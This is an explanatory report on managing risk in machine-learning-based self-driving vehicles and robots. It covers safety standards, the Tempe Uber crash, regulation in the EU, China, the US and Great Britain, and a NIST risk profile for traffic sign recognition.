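# Managing risk in self-driving vehicles and robots that use machine learning

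## What machine learning changes in safety engineering

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate, brake and watch its surroundings without a human driver. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system (ADS). Robots in warehouses, factories and homes do related work at lower speed, moving through cluttered places and handling objects near people. Both now depend on machine learning, in which developers adjust a model's parameters until it reproduces a behaviour from examples, instead of writing rules for it. A part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a pedestrian detector built this way, is called a learning-enabled component.

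Safety engineering and general AI frameworks are both meant to manage the resulting risk. Safety engineering developed in industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. Its main standards for road vehicles are ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers inadequate performance in systems that have no fault. General AI frameworks are much newer. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, applies to any kind of AI, whether it sorts job applications or steers a car. A developer of self-driving vehicles may have to use both approaches, which are hard to combine in places, partly because of how trained models fail.

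### From sensors to motion

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes driving software as a chain that runs from sensing through perception and planning to control. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Errors pass down the chain, so if perception labels a walking person as a stationary object, planning will pick a path as though she were standing still.

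Trained models are common in perception and increasingly appear in prediction and planning, while conventional code often still handles low-level control. Some developers use an end-to-end model, a single trained network that maps sensor input to a driving path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older code for such a model, and that the contrast with Waymo, the robotaxi company, is smaller than Tesla's fans suppose. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) describes one large model that uses camera, lidar and radar data to produce both predictions about other road users and driving actions. Robot developers have also moved toward single models. The vision-language-action models in *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of robots on household chores, combine camera images, a plain-language instruction and the robot's movements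 in one policy, the function that picks the next action.

Ullrich and colleagues note that when modules have fixed interfaces, engineers can check or replace one module without re-examining the rest, provided it meets its specification. An end-to-end network has no such interfaces, so engineers cannot check or replace part of it in this way.

Developers also limit a system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary for how human and machine divide the driving. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, the software at most assists, and a human must watch the road constantly. From Level 3, the system performs the complete driving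 task while engaged, and only Levels 3 to 5 count as an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3 a person must still take over on request, at Level 4 the system must be able to bring itself to a safe stop, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a human could.

### Three sources of harm

Functional safety is protection against harm from faults in hardware or software. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a software module that expects a temperature in Celsius in a system that works in Fahrenheit.

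A system can also cause harm when nothing has broken. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) describes a vehicle that passes a row of parked cars at a speed that would be fine on an empty street. A pedestrian steps out from between two of the cars, and the vehicle cannot stop in time. Every part works, but nobody specified that hidden areas may contain people. Protection against this kind of harm is called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

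Attacks differ from accidental failures because someone intends them. In *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024) treat security as a separate perspective from safety, concerned with keeping outsiders from gaining access or control. For example, an intruder could reach a vehicle's internal network and send a false braking command. Past failure rates help little here, since an attacker can choose the moment and repeat whatever works.

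Machine learning adds most to the type of harm that SOTIF addresses. When a trained detector misses a pedestrian, the computer has usually run the model exactly as built, so engineers will not find a broken part.

### Why trained models strain the classical methods

Classical safety engineering for software is based on written requirements. Engineers identify hazards, set a safety goal for each, refine the goals into requirements for individual software components, and check each refinement against the one above it. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe ISO 26262 as assuming that if developers work carefully enough, the remaining risk will be acceptable, so nobody has to measure the software's error rate.

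Conventional safety engineering relies on a complete specification, and Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules can only partly define human categories, which is why developers turned to examples. A training set cannot replace the specification, because it is a finite sample that may not even be representative, while a specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the model to those same examples.

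Salay and Czarnecki put numbers on the damage. ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods, and the standard recommends each one more or less strongly depending on the integrity level *a*, a grade of how much rigour the risk demands. For verification and for testing separately, they computed the share of methods that still work:

$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

Here *C(m)* is 1 if method *m* remains usable and 0 if not, and *R(m,a)* is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. For a component with readable code but no specification, an average of 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable across the four levels. For a component with a specification but an unreadable implementation, the averages are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. A neural pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor a readable implementation,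 so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can remain usable.

That count is too strict because it treats a specification as all or nothing. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests using partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians must be under nine feet tall, which lets software discard taller detections as false alarms. But a height limit catches only false alarms, and doesn't help when the software misses a pedestrian, which is the error that kills people.

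To catch missed pedestrians, the same work proposes two redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement reveals a possible failure. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are independent. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if the second recogniser also misses half of the pedestrians the first one misses, because dark clothing or an odd posture defeats both, they both miss one pedestrian in 2,000. That is 500 times as many joint failures with the same individual error rates.

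Errors also cluster in time and place. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that operating data can cluster by route and weather and may contain correlated failures. A detector that misses someone in one camera frame will often miss the same person in the next, so ten frames a second do not give it ten independent chances to detect them. Tools can also share weaknesses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving all build on one foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to several tasks. This may improve all three, but the tools meant to find a gap in the shared model might miss it because they have the same gap.

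Retraining also makes the effects of a change harder to trace. A programmer who fixes a bug in ordinary code can usually say which lines changed and what depends on them, but retraining can shift parameters throughout a network. A version that handles cyclists better may handle wheelchairs worse. Test results and road miles from the old version therefore come from a system somewhat different from the one now on the road.

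Even if a model is never updated, the data it receives in use can differ from the data it learned from. This is called distribution shift. In its simplest form, covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *p(x)* changes while the correct answer for any given input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues cite a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, when people look different in the images but should still be classified as people. Distribution shift can occur even when a vehicle stays inside its ODD. The developer of a car for the European market can say in advance that Chinese traffic signs are outside the ODD, but the model may also not have learned a rare European sign that is inside it.

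The best recent measurements come from robotics. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies on simulated tabletop tasks, first under familiar conditions and then under 42 kinds of change, such as a moved object, a shifted camera or a disrupted command.

| Condition | Range of success rates across the 17 policies |
|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 63.8–98.5% |
| Change in place before the task begins | 33.9–71.2% |
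| Change during the task | 35.3–81.8% |

Scores in familiar conditions did not reliably rank the policies. One policy scored 97.8% in familiar conditions and another scored 93.3%, but when conditions changed mid-task, the first scored 70.1% and the second 73.8%. Some high-scoring systems carried out the original grasp after the experimenters had taken the object away. The percentages do not carry over to a road or a factory floor, but they are a good reason to distrust a test score from conditions that resemble the training data.

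Nolte and colleagues think engineers blame machine learning for too much. Any system that drives in public, however it is built, will meet situations that nobody foresaw, and hand-written code would fail just as easily with the pedestrian behind the parked cars. They do accept that some problems are specific to trained models, such as opaque internals and outputs that can change sharply after a slight change in input. Their view seems right, and it means that better models alone will not close gaps in the description of what the vehicle has to cope with.

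### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with a developmental automated driving system (ADS) from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber limited testing in the area to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, but allowed it in any lighting. The vehicle was within those limits, and its ADS reported no sensor or system failure on the trip.

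| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
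| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path | Emergency recognised; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path | Suppression ends; audible alert and plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds and never labelled her a pedestrian. Unstable labels are a common weakness of perception systems, and developers should expect them. They were fatal here because the software discarded the object's earlier positions each time the label changed. It therefore kept treating her as a new object with no direction of travel, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk,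 even though Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators trained for such pedestrians.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The design also ruled out emergency braking that could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 m from the pedestrian. At the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², stopping takes at least 19.3²/(2 × 7), or about 27 m, so the ADS could no longer avoid her within its own limits. A rough estimate from the logged speeds suggests that braking from that moment would still have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph with the gradual build-up of braking force that Uber allowed at the time, and to about 23 mph with the faster build-up it adopted afterwards.

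The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

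The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each vehicle from two people to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras that faced the operators. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing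 factors.

### Two meanings of risk

Any framework would count a death like this one as a risk, but frameworks differ in what else they count. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be positive, negative or both. The harms include threats to civil liberties and rights, and they can affect individuals, organisations, society or the environment. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to bear, within applicable laws and sector rules. The framework is being revised.

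The automotive standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Nolte and colleagues observe that it and many other technical standards tie risk to physical harm. The definition leaves out benefits. Some researchers want a broader definition that would cover, for example, a driverless car that gets in the way of an ambulance crew without touching anyone.

NIST's practice starts from the AI system and works outward to its possible effects, while safety engineering starts from a hazard and works back to everything that could cause it, whether or not AI is involved. A reviewer of Uber's test vehicle who started from the AI would first examine the classifier and its unstable labels. They would also consider the video of employees' faces, which is a privacy issue and falls outside an analysis of physical injury. An engineer who started from "the vehicle hits a pedestrian"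 would examine the classifier too, along with possible causes that are not trained models: the discarded tracking history, the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo system and the empty second seat.

The starting point can even affect which systems get attention first. A safety engineer would rank a lidar-based pedestrian detector near the top from the start, because a missed pedestrian leads directly to the hazard. NIST suggests that AI may deserve lower initial priority if it interacts only with other computer systems and learned from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. A detector that reports only to a planner closely fits that description. NIST also notes that such systems can have downstream safety implications, and it gives higher priority to AI whose outputs affect people even indirectly, so a careful reader would still rank the detector high.

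## Finding which laws and regulations apply

NIST's framework is voluntary, and ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 bind a company only where a law, an approval authority or a customer's contract requires them. A developer therefore has to start with the law. Which laws apply depends less on how a model works than on the product that uses it. Suppose a company trains one network to detect people and sells it to a carmaker, a robotaxi operator and a maker of factory robots. In the European Union alone, the three customers face different rules for the same network.

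### Sorting the rules by product and market

A developer can narrow the field in five steps.

1. Decide whether the product is a road vehicle or a machine. Cars and robotaxis fall under vehicle law. A robot arm, or a driverless cart that never leaves the factory, falls under machinery and workplace law.
2. For a road vehicle, establish who has to watch the road. If a human does (Level 2 or below), the rules on driver assistance apply. From Level 3, the rules on automated driving systems apply.
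3. Find out who decides, before sale, that the vehicle meets the rules. In the EU, the UK, Japan and China, a public authority does. In the United States and Canada, the manufacturer does.
4. Separate permission to sell from permission to operate. A robotaxi company usually needs both, and the second often comes from a state, a city or a transport ministry.
5. Check whether a general AI law covers anything that remains, including AI tools that surround the product but do not drive it.

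### Type approval, self-certification and the UN rules

Under type approval, a public authority examines a vehicle type before sale and certifies that it meets the regulations. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply, and the regulator checks afterwards and can order a recall.

Two UN treaties reflect this split. Countries that apply a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a carmaker with an approval from Germany does not need a second one in Japan. The 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States and China, produces Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), which involve no approvals. A country that votes for a GTR must put it through its own rule-making process but can still reject it.

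On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and a closely related text, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under the 1998 Agreement. Both cover automated driving and require the manufacturer to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour, according to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

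Despite the vote, Regulation No. 185 remains a draft until the end of January 2027, so no developer can hold an approval under it in December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take roughly a month to come into force, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object in that time. Otherwise, it takes effect when the six months end, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it yet.

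A country can belong to the 1958 Agreement without offering a route to approval. Australia is a member but issues no type approvals, as its delegate pointed out in a session report reproduced in *ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

Both texts are likely to change. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. The guide is detailed, but its author compiled it with language models and warns readers to check the originals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that Japan wants the working group to consider whether end-to-end models need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find the root cause of a crash.

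### Cars and robotaxis in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most developed general AI law that vehicle and robot makers will encounter. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. A car's pedestrian detector seems clearly to qualify. Providers of high-risk systems have duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

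Most of the AI Act's duties do not apply directly to self-driving vehicles, because the laws on road vehicles are listed in Section B of its Annex I. The duties do apply alongside the laws in Section A, which cover products such as toys and lifts. Under those laws, manufacturers show that they meet broad safety requirements, usually by following agreed standards. Section B covers sectors such as aviation, rail and road vehicles, where authorities already check products against detailed technical rules. It includes the EU's type-approval law for motor vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, and the General Safety Regulation, (EU) 2019/2144. Lawmakers did not want a second regime to interfere with these authorities and their procedures.

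The current wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. Only the Act's classification rule, a provision on testing in real-world conditions and Articles 102 to 112 now apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. Several of those articles require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for a sector. AI-specific duties will therefore apply to the pedestrian detector only through future vehicle rules, which the Commission has no deadline to write.

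Vehicle law still sets requirements for the detector. Since July 7, 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Uber had switched off this kind of system in the Tempe car. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, at first only in small production series. UN regulations can enter EU type approval either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025), and Regulation No. 185 could enter either way if it passes.

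A robotaxi operator must also comply with national traffic law. Germany, for example, requires separate approvals for a driverless vehicle and the area where it may operate.

The AI Act can still apply to tools used alongside the vehicle. If a company used AI to score its safety operators' attention from cabin video and judged their performance by the scores, that tool would probably count as a high-risk employment system under Annex III of the Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for such systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than originally planned.

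### Factory robots and the Machinery Regulation

Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A, so the maker of a robot with a learned safety function expected to have to comply with both the AI Act and machinery law. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, to Section B. In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

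Those acts must apply by August 2, 2028, and must cover the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists duties that include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, a manufacturer can follow the standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will then presume that the robot meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

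The Machinery Regulation also has its own rules on machine learning, which apply from January 20, 2027, to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An independent body must assess such a component, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour could foreseeably evolve after sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

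It is unclear which systems count as "self-evolving". Many robot makers freeze a trained model before shipping it, so its behaviour is learned but no longer changes. On a narrow reading, a frozen person detector is not self-evolving and may need no independent assessment. It would then also fall outside the coming AI requirements, because under Article 6(1) of the AI Act a component is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. That would be a poor result, since a frozen detector can still fail when the factory changes its lighting or its workers' clothing. A cautious manufacturer would settle the question with an assessment body before finishing the design.

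The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component in the Omnibus, so AI that only assists users or improves efficiency does not qualify merely because it is part of a regulated machine. A model that schedules a robot's maintenance to reduce downtime would normally be excluded. A learned policy that moves the robot's arm is harder to exclude, even though its purpose may be speed, because the definition also includes any component whose malfunction endangers people, and an arm that moves the wrong way can injure someone.

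### Should sector law carry the AI duties?

The main argument for the sector approach is that it avoids double assessment. Without it, a robot maker could have to meet two sets of requirements and prepare two sets of documents for a single safety function. Sector authorities also look at the whole product, so they are more likely to catch causes of harm outside the trained model, such as several of the causes of the Tempe crash.

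The AI Act already let manufacturers include AI checks in their existing risk and quality systems, which weakens the argument that the machinery amendment was needed to avoid duplication. For products that remain in Section A, the Omnibus offers a less drastic remedy by letting the Commission limit particular AI duties where sector law gives equal or better protection. Lawmakers could have treated machinery the same way. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, says the machinery amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious.

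Critics of the approach can point to delay and uneven protection. For machinery, the move adds no delay if the Commission keeps to its timetable, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for AI in all Annex I products from August 2027 to August 2028 anyway. But if the Commission is late, the AI Act's duties will not apply to machinery in the meantime. Factory workers can expect AI-specific requirements for some robots by August 2028, while no date is set for road vehicles, including the robotaxis that pedestrians encounter. Sector authorities seem better placed to judge a complete vehicle or robot, but the EU should have given the Commission a deadline for vehicles as well.

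### China

China published a binding national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, 2026. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, explains that the standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human. China's industry ministry will enforce the standard through type approval, with a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety file and third-party tests. The standard follows GTR No. 26 but adds test scenarios for Chinese traffic and stronger duties to inform users.

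New vehicle types must comply from July 1, 2027 and all types from July 1, 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A model approved before the first date therefore has until the second to comply. China had already given conditional approval to two Level 3 models in 2025, as Cheng reported in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

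Robotaxi companies also have to follow city rules, which can be specific. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on October 30, 2026. If a driverless vehicle becomes stranded, the company must send staff to reach it within 15 minutes. Each vehicle must have its own remote safety officer by default, although the city can allow one officer to cover up to three vehicles.

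A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the ADS is driving. It would also require a test of whether the vehicle obeys traffic rules before the authorities allow it onto the market. In November 2026, a national standards committee published six draft documents on AI in vehicles, which would remain guidance even in final form. Two of them cover developing and testing end-to-end models.

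### The United States

No federal authority approves an ADS before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, none of which yet sets a performance level for automated driving. A company therefore does not need federal permission to add an ADS to a car that keeps its ordinary controls, but it does need an exemption if the design leaves out something the standards require, such as a brake pedal.

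NHTSA offers two kinds of exemption. A Special Exemption allows research, demonstrations and similar uses. Since April 2025, it has been available for vehicles built in the United States as well as imports. A General Exemption allows sale or commercial service. An applicant can qualify, for example, by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA used to fix the terms for the life of the vehicle, but it now attaches operating conditions that it can revise as the ADS develops. Federal law has capped most General Exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year. In July 2026, the Transportation Secretary asked Congress to lift such caps and create a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

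Those state laws matter most to robotaxi companies. California, for example, requires one permit to operate driverless vehicles and another to charge passengers, while other states require much less.

Some federal duties apply after a vehicle reaches the road. Under a standing order, companies must report certain crashes that involve an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged ADS crashes between June and the end of 2025. It can also open investigations, and it can seek a recall when it finds a safety defect, even if the vehicle meets every standard.

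NHTSA published two notices on July 31, 2026, neither of which creates a new duty for developers. In one, NHTSA asks for comments on how companies should apply for General Exemptions. In the other, it begins updating the voluntary federal guidance on automated driving for the first time since 2017. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and road works, and comments are open until July 31, 2027.

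Binding changes are coming slowly. NHTSA has proposed removing or rewriting requirements for gear displays, windscreen wipers, defrosters, tyre labels and brakes in vehicles without manual controls. In March 2026 it also began work on the first performance standard for automated driving. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

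That standard may be quite different from GTR No. 26, even though the United States voted for the GTR. US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The UN texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a report by the drafting group's co-chair reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An assessor has to judge whether a safety case is convincing, and two competent assessors may disagree.

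Factory robots need no federal approval before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specific to robots, so it relies on general rules for machinery and on the employer's duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards.

### Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs authorisation as well as type approval. The Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while the system is in control. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator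 must oversee the journey.

Most of this depends on secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward permits for pilot taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. A robotaxi company therefore has to check the permit scheme first, while a carmaker that wants to sell private self-driving cars has to plan for the full Act.

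The Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 cover factory robots in Great Britain. They are based on the EU's older machinery directive and have no special rules for machine learning. Northern Ireland follows the EU's machinery rules.

### What is binding, and from when

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Market and product | Binding | Voluntary, draft or planned |
|---|---|---|
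| EU, passenger car | Type approval; pedestrian-detecting emergency braking since July 7, 2026 | UN Regulation No. 185, a draft until the end of January 2027; AI requirements in vehicle law, no date |
| EU, robotaxi | Type approval; national permission to operate | As for passenger cars |
| EU, factory robot | Machinery Regulation from January 20, 2027; added AI requirements due by August 2, 2028 | Standards that give a presumption of conformity |
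| China, passenger car | Level 2 standard from January 1, 2027; GB 44721-2026 from July 1, 2027 (new types) and July 1, 2028 (all types) | Draft traffic law; draft guidance on vehicle AI |
| China, robotaxi | GB 44721-2026 on the same dates; city rules | As for passenger cars |
| US, passenger car | Self-certification to federal standards; crash reporting | Updated ADS guidance; ADS performance standard, planned by January 2029; GTR No. 26 unless adopted into US law |
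| US, robotaxi | As for passenger cars, plus state permits where required and an exemption if the vehicle lacks required equipment | As for passenger cars |
| US, factory robot | General workplace safety law | Industry robot standards |
| Great Britain, passenger car | Type approval | Full authorisation regime, planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Great Britain, robotaxi | Type approval or another vehicle approval | Pilot permits, planned from spring 2026; full regime as for passenger cars |
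| Great Britain, factory robot | Machinery regulations of 2008 | Industry robot standards |

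## Applying the NIST AI framework to a perception function

The rules that apply to a product set out what an authority will check, but leave most of the everyday work of finding, ranking and treating risks to the company. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) offers one way to organise that work. It groups 72 short statements of what a well-run organisation has in place, called subcategories, under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose and what could go wrong, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what to do about each risk. Govern also applies throughout the other three. NIST does not intend the list as a checklist, and a company can pick the subcategories that suit it.

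The NIST AI framework is general because it has to suit hiring software as well as cars, so users can write a profile that applies it to one setting. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) applies it to the perception function that finds and classifies signs in camera images, in vehicles at Level 3 and above. NIST hosts the profile but did not write it. The profile is version 0.0 and is intended as a starting point. It is worth following closely because it covers everything from job titles to risk scores, and because sign recognition is one of the simplest perception tasks, since a stop sign, unlike a pedestrian's next move, has one right answer.

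### Govern: who does what

Carlton and Eshete list 26 kinds of people and organisations with a role in managing the risk, from data engineers to the general public. Senior management makes the final decisions and sets the risk tolerance, which is how much risk the company will accept to reach its goals. An AI risk management specialist keeps the risk register, which lists each known risk with its likelihood, impact, owner and planned response, and presents it at governance meetings. Model engineers document how they chose and trained the model. Test experts record expected and actual results. Procurement staff assess bought-in components, and purchase contracts require suppliers to report incidents. Anyone who finds a risk tells the specialist at once, because a failure could kill someone. Staff can raise serious concerns discreetly and without reprisal.

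Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan at the time of the Tempe crash. A company that followed this part of the profile would at least have had to name people responsible for safety and write a safety plan.

Surprisingly, none of the 26 roles on the list is a functional safety engineer. The profile's table of legal requirements and standards includes a US rule on protecting occupants and ISO standards on sensor interfaces and map data, but omits ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Carlton and Eshete do recommend failure mode and effects analysis, a standard safety technique in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow. But a company could fill every role on the list without making anyone responsible for the hazards of the whole vehicle. NIST did not cause this gap, since it tells users to take cues from safety practice in fields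 such as transportation and to align with the standards there.

### Map: from the purpose to the register

Mapping starts by defining what the function is for and where it will operate. Carlton and Eshete describe seven kinds of US sign, including speed limits, warnings, route markers and construction signs. Most are fixed beside the road, but a construction worker may hold one by hand, and a school bus has a stop sign that folds out. The developer also has to document the training data's limits and tell users about them. A model that learned only US signs may misread a Canadian speed limit, which is in kilometres per hour.

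The profile also draws on a public survey in which 57% of respondents said they would not fully trust an automated vehicle that performed ten times better than a human driver. Carlton and Eshete conclude that developers should aim for more than ten times better, and they apply this target to sign recognition. The target does not follow from the survey, because the question was about driving, not reading signs, and the responses don't establish what multiple, if any, would be enough for those who said no. "Ten times better" also needs a unit. If attentive drivers overlooked one stop sign in 1,000 (an invented figure), ten times better would mean overlooking one in 10,000, but a target in crashes per mile would be a different requirement. NIST warns that human baselines are hard to set because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

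The mapping ends with a register of 23 risks, most of them written as if-then statements. For example, if the vehicle does not recognise a school bus's extended stop sign, it may try to pass the bus. This format is useful because it makes the writer connect a technical failure to its effect on the road. Seven entries concern cyberattacks or road signs that someone has tampered with. Others concern worn or fallen signs, suppliers that test poorly and staff who leave.

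### Measure: scoring the register

Carlton and Eshete score each risk by adding two ranks:

$$\text{risk score} = \text{likelihood} + \text{impact}$$

Likelihood is scored as 1 (unlikely), 2 (possible), 3 (likely) or 4 (certain), and impact as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (major). Their sum is low at 2 or 3, moderate at 4, high at 5, and critical at 6 or 7. The table shows five of the 23 entries.

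| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree or other object hides a sign | Likely (3) | Major (3) | 6, critical | Mitigate |
| System does not recognise a school bus's stop sign | Possible (2) | Major (3) | 5, high | Mitigate |
| Distribution shift | Unlikely (1) | Major (3) | 4, moderate | Watch |
| System misses a sign or misidentifies its type | Unlikely (1) | Major (3) | 4, moderate | Watch |
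| Sensors capture private details of bystanders | Possible (2) | Minor (1) | 3, low | Mitigate |

The scores do little to separate the risks. Eighteen of the 23 risks have a major impact, and 13 have the same total score of 4, so a manager with money for five fixes would get little help in choosing among them.

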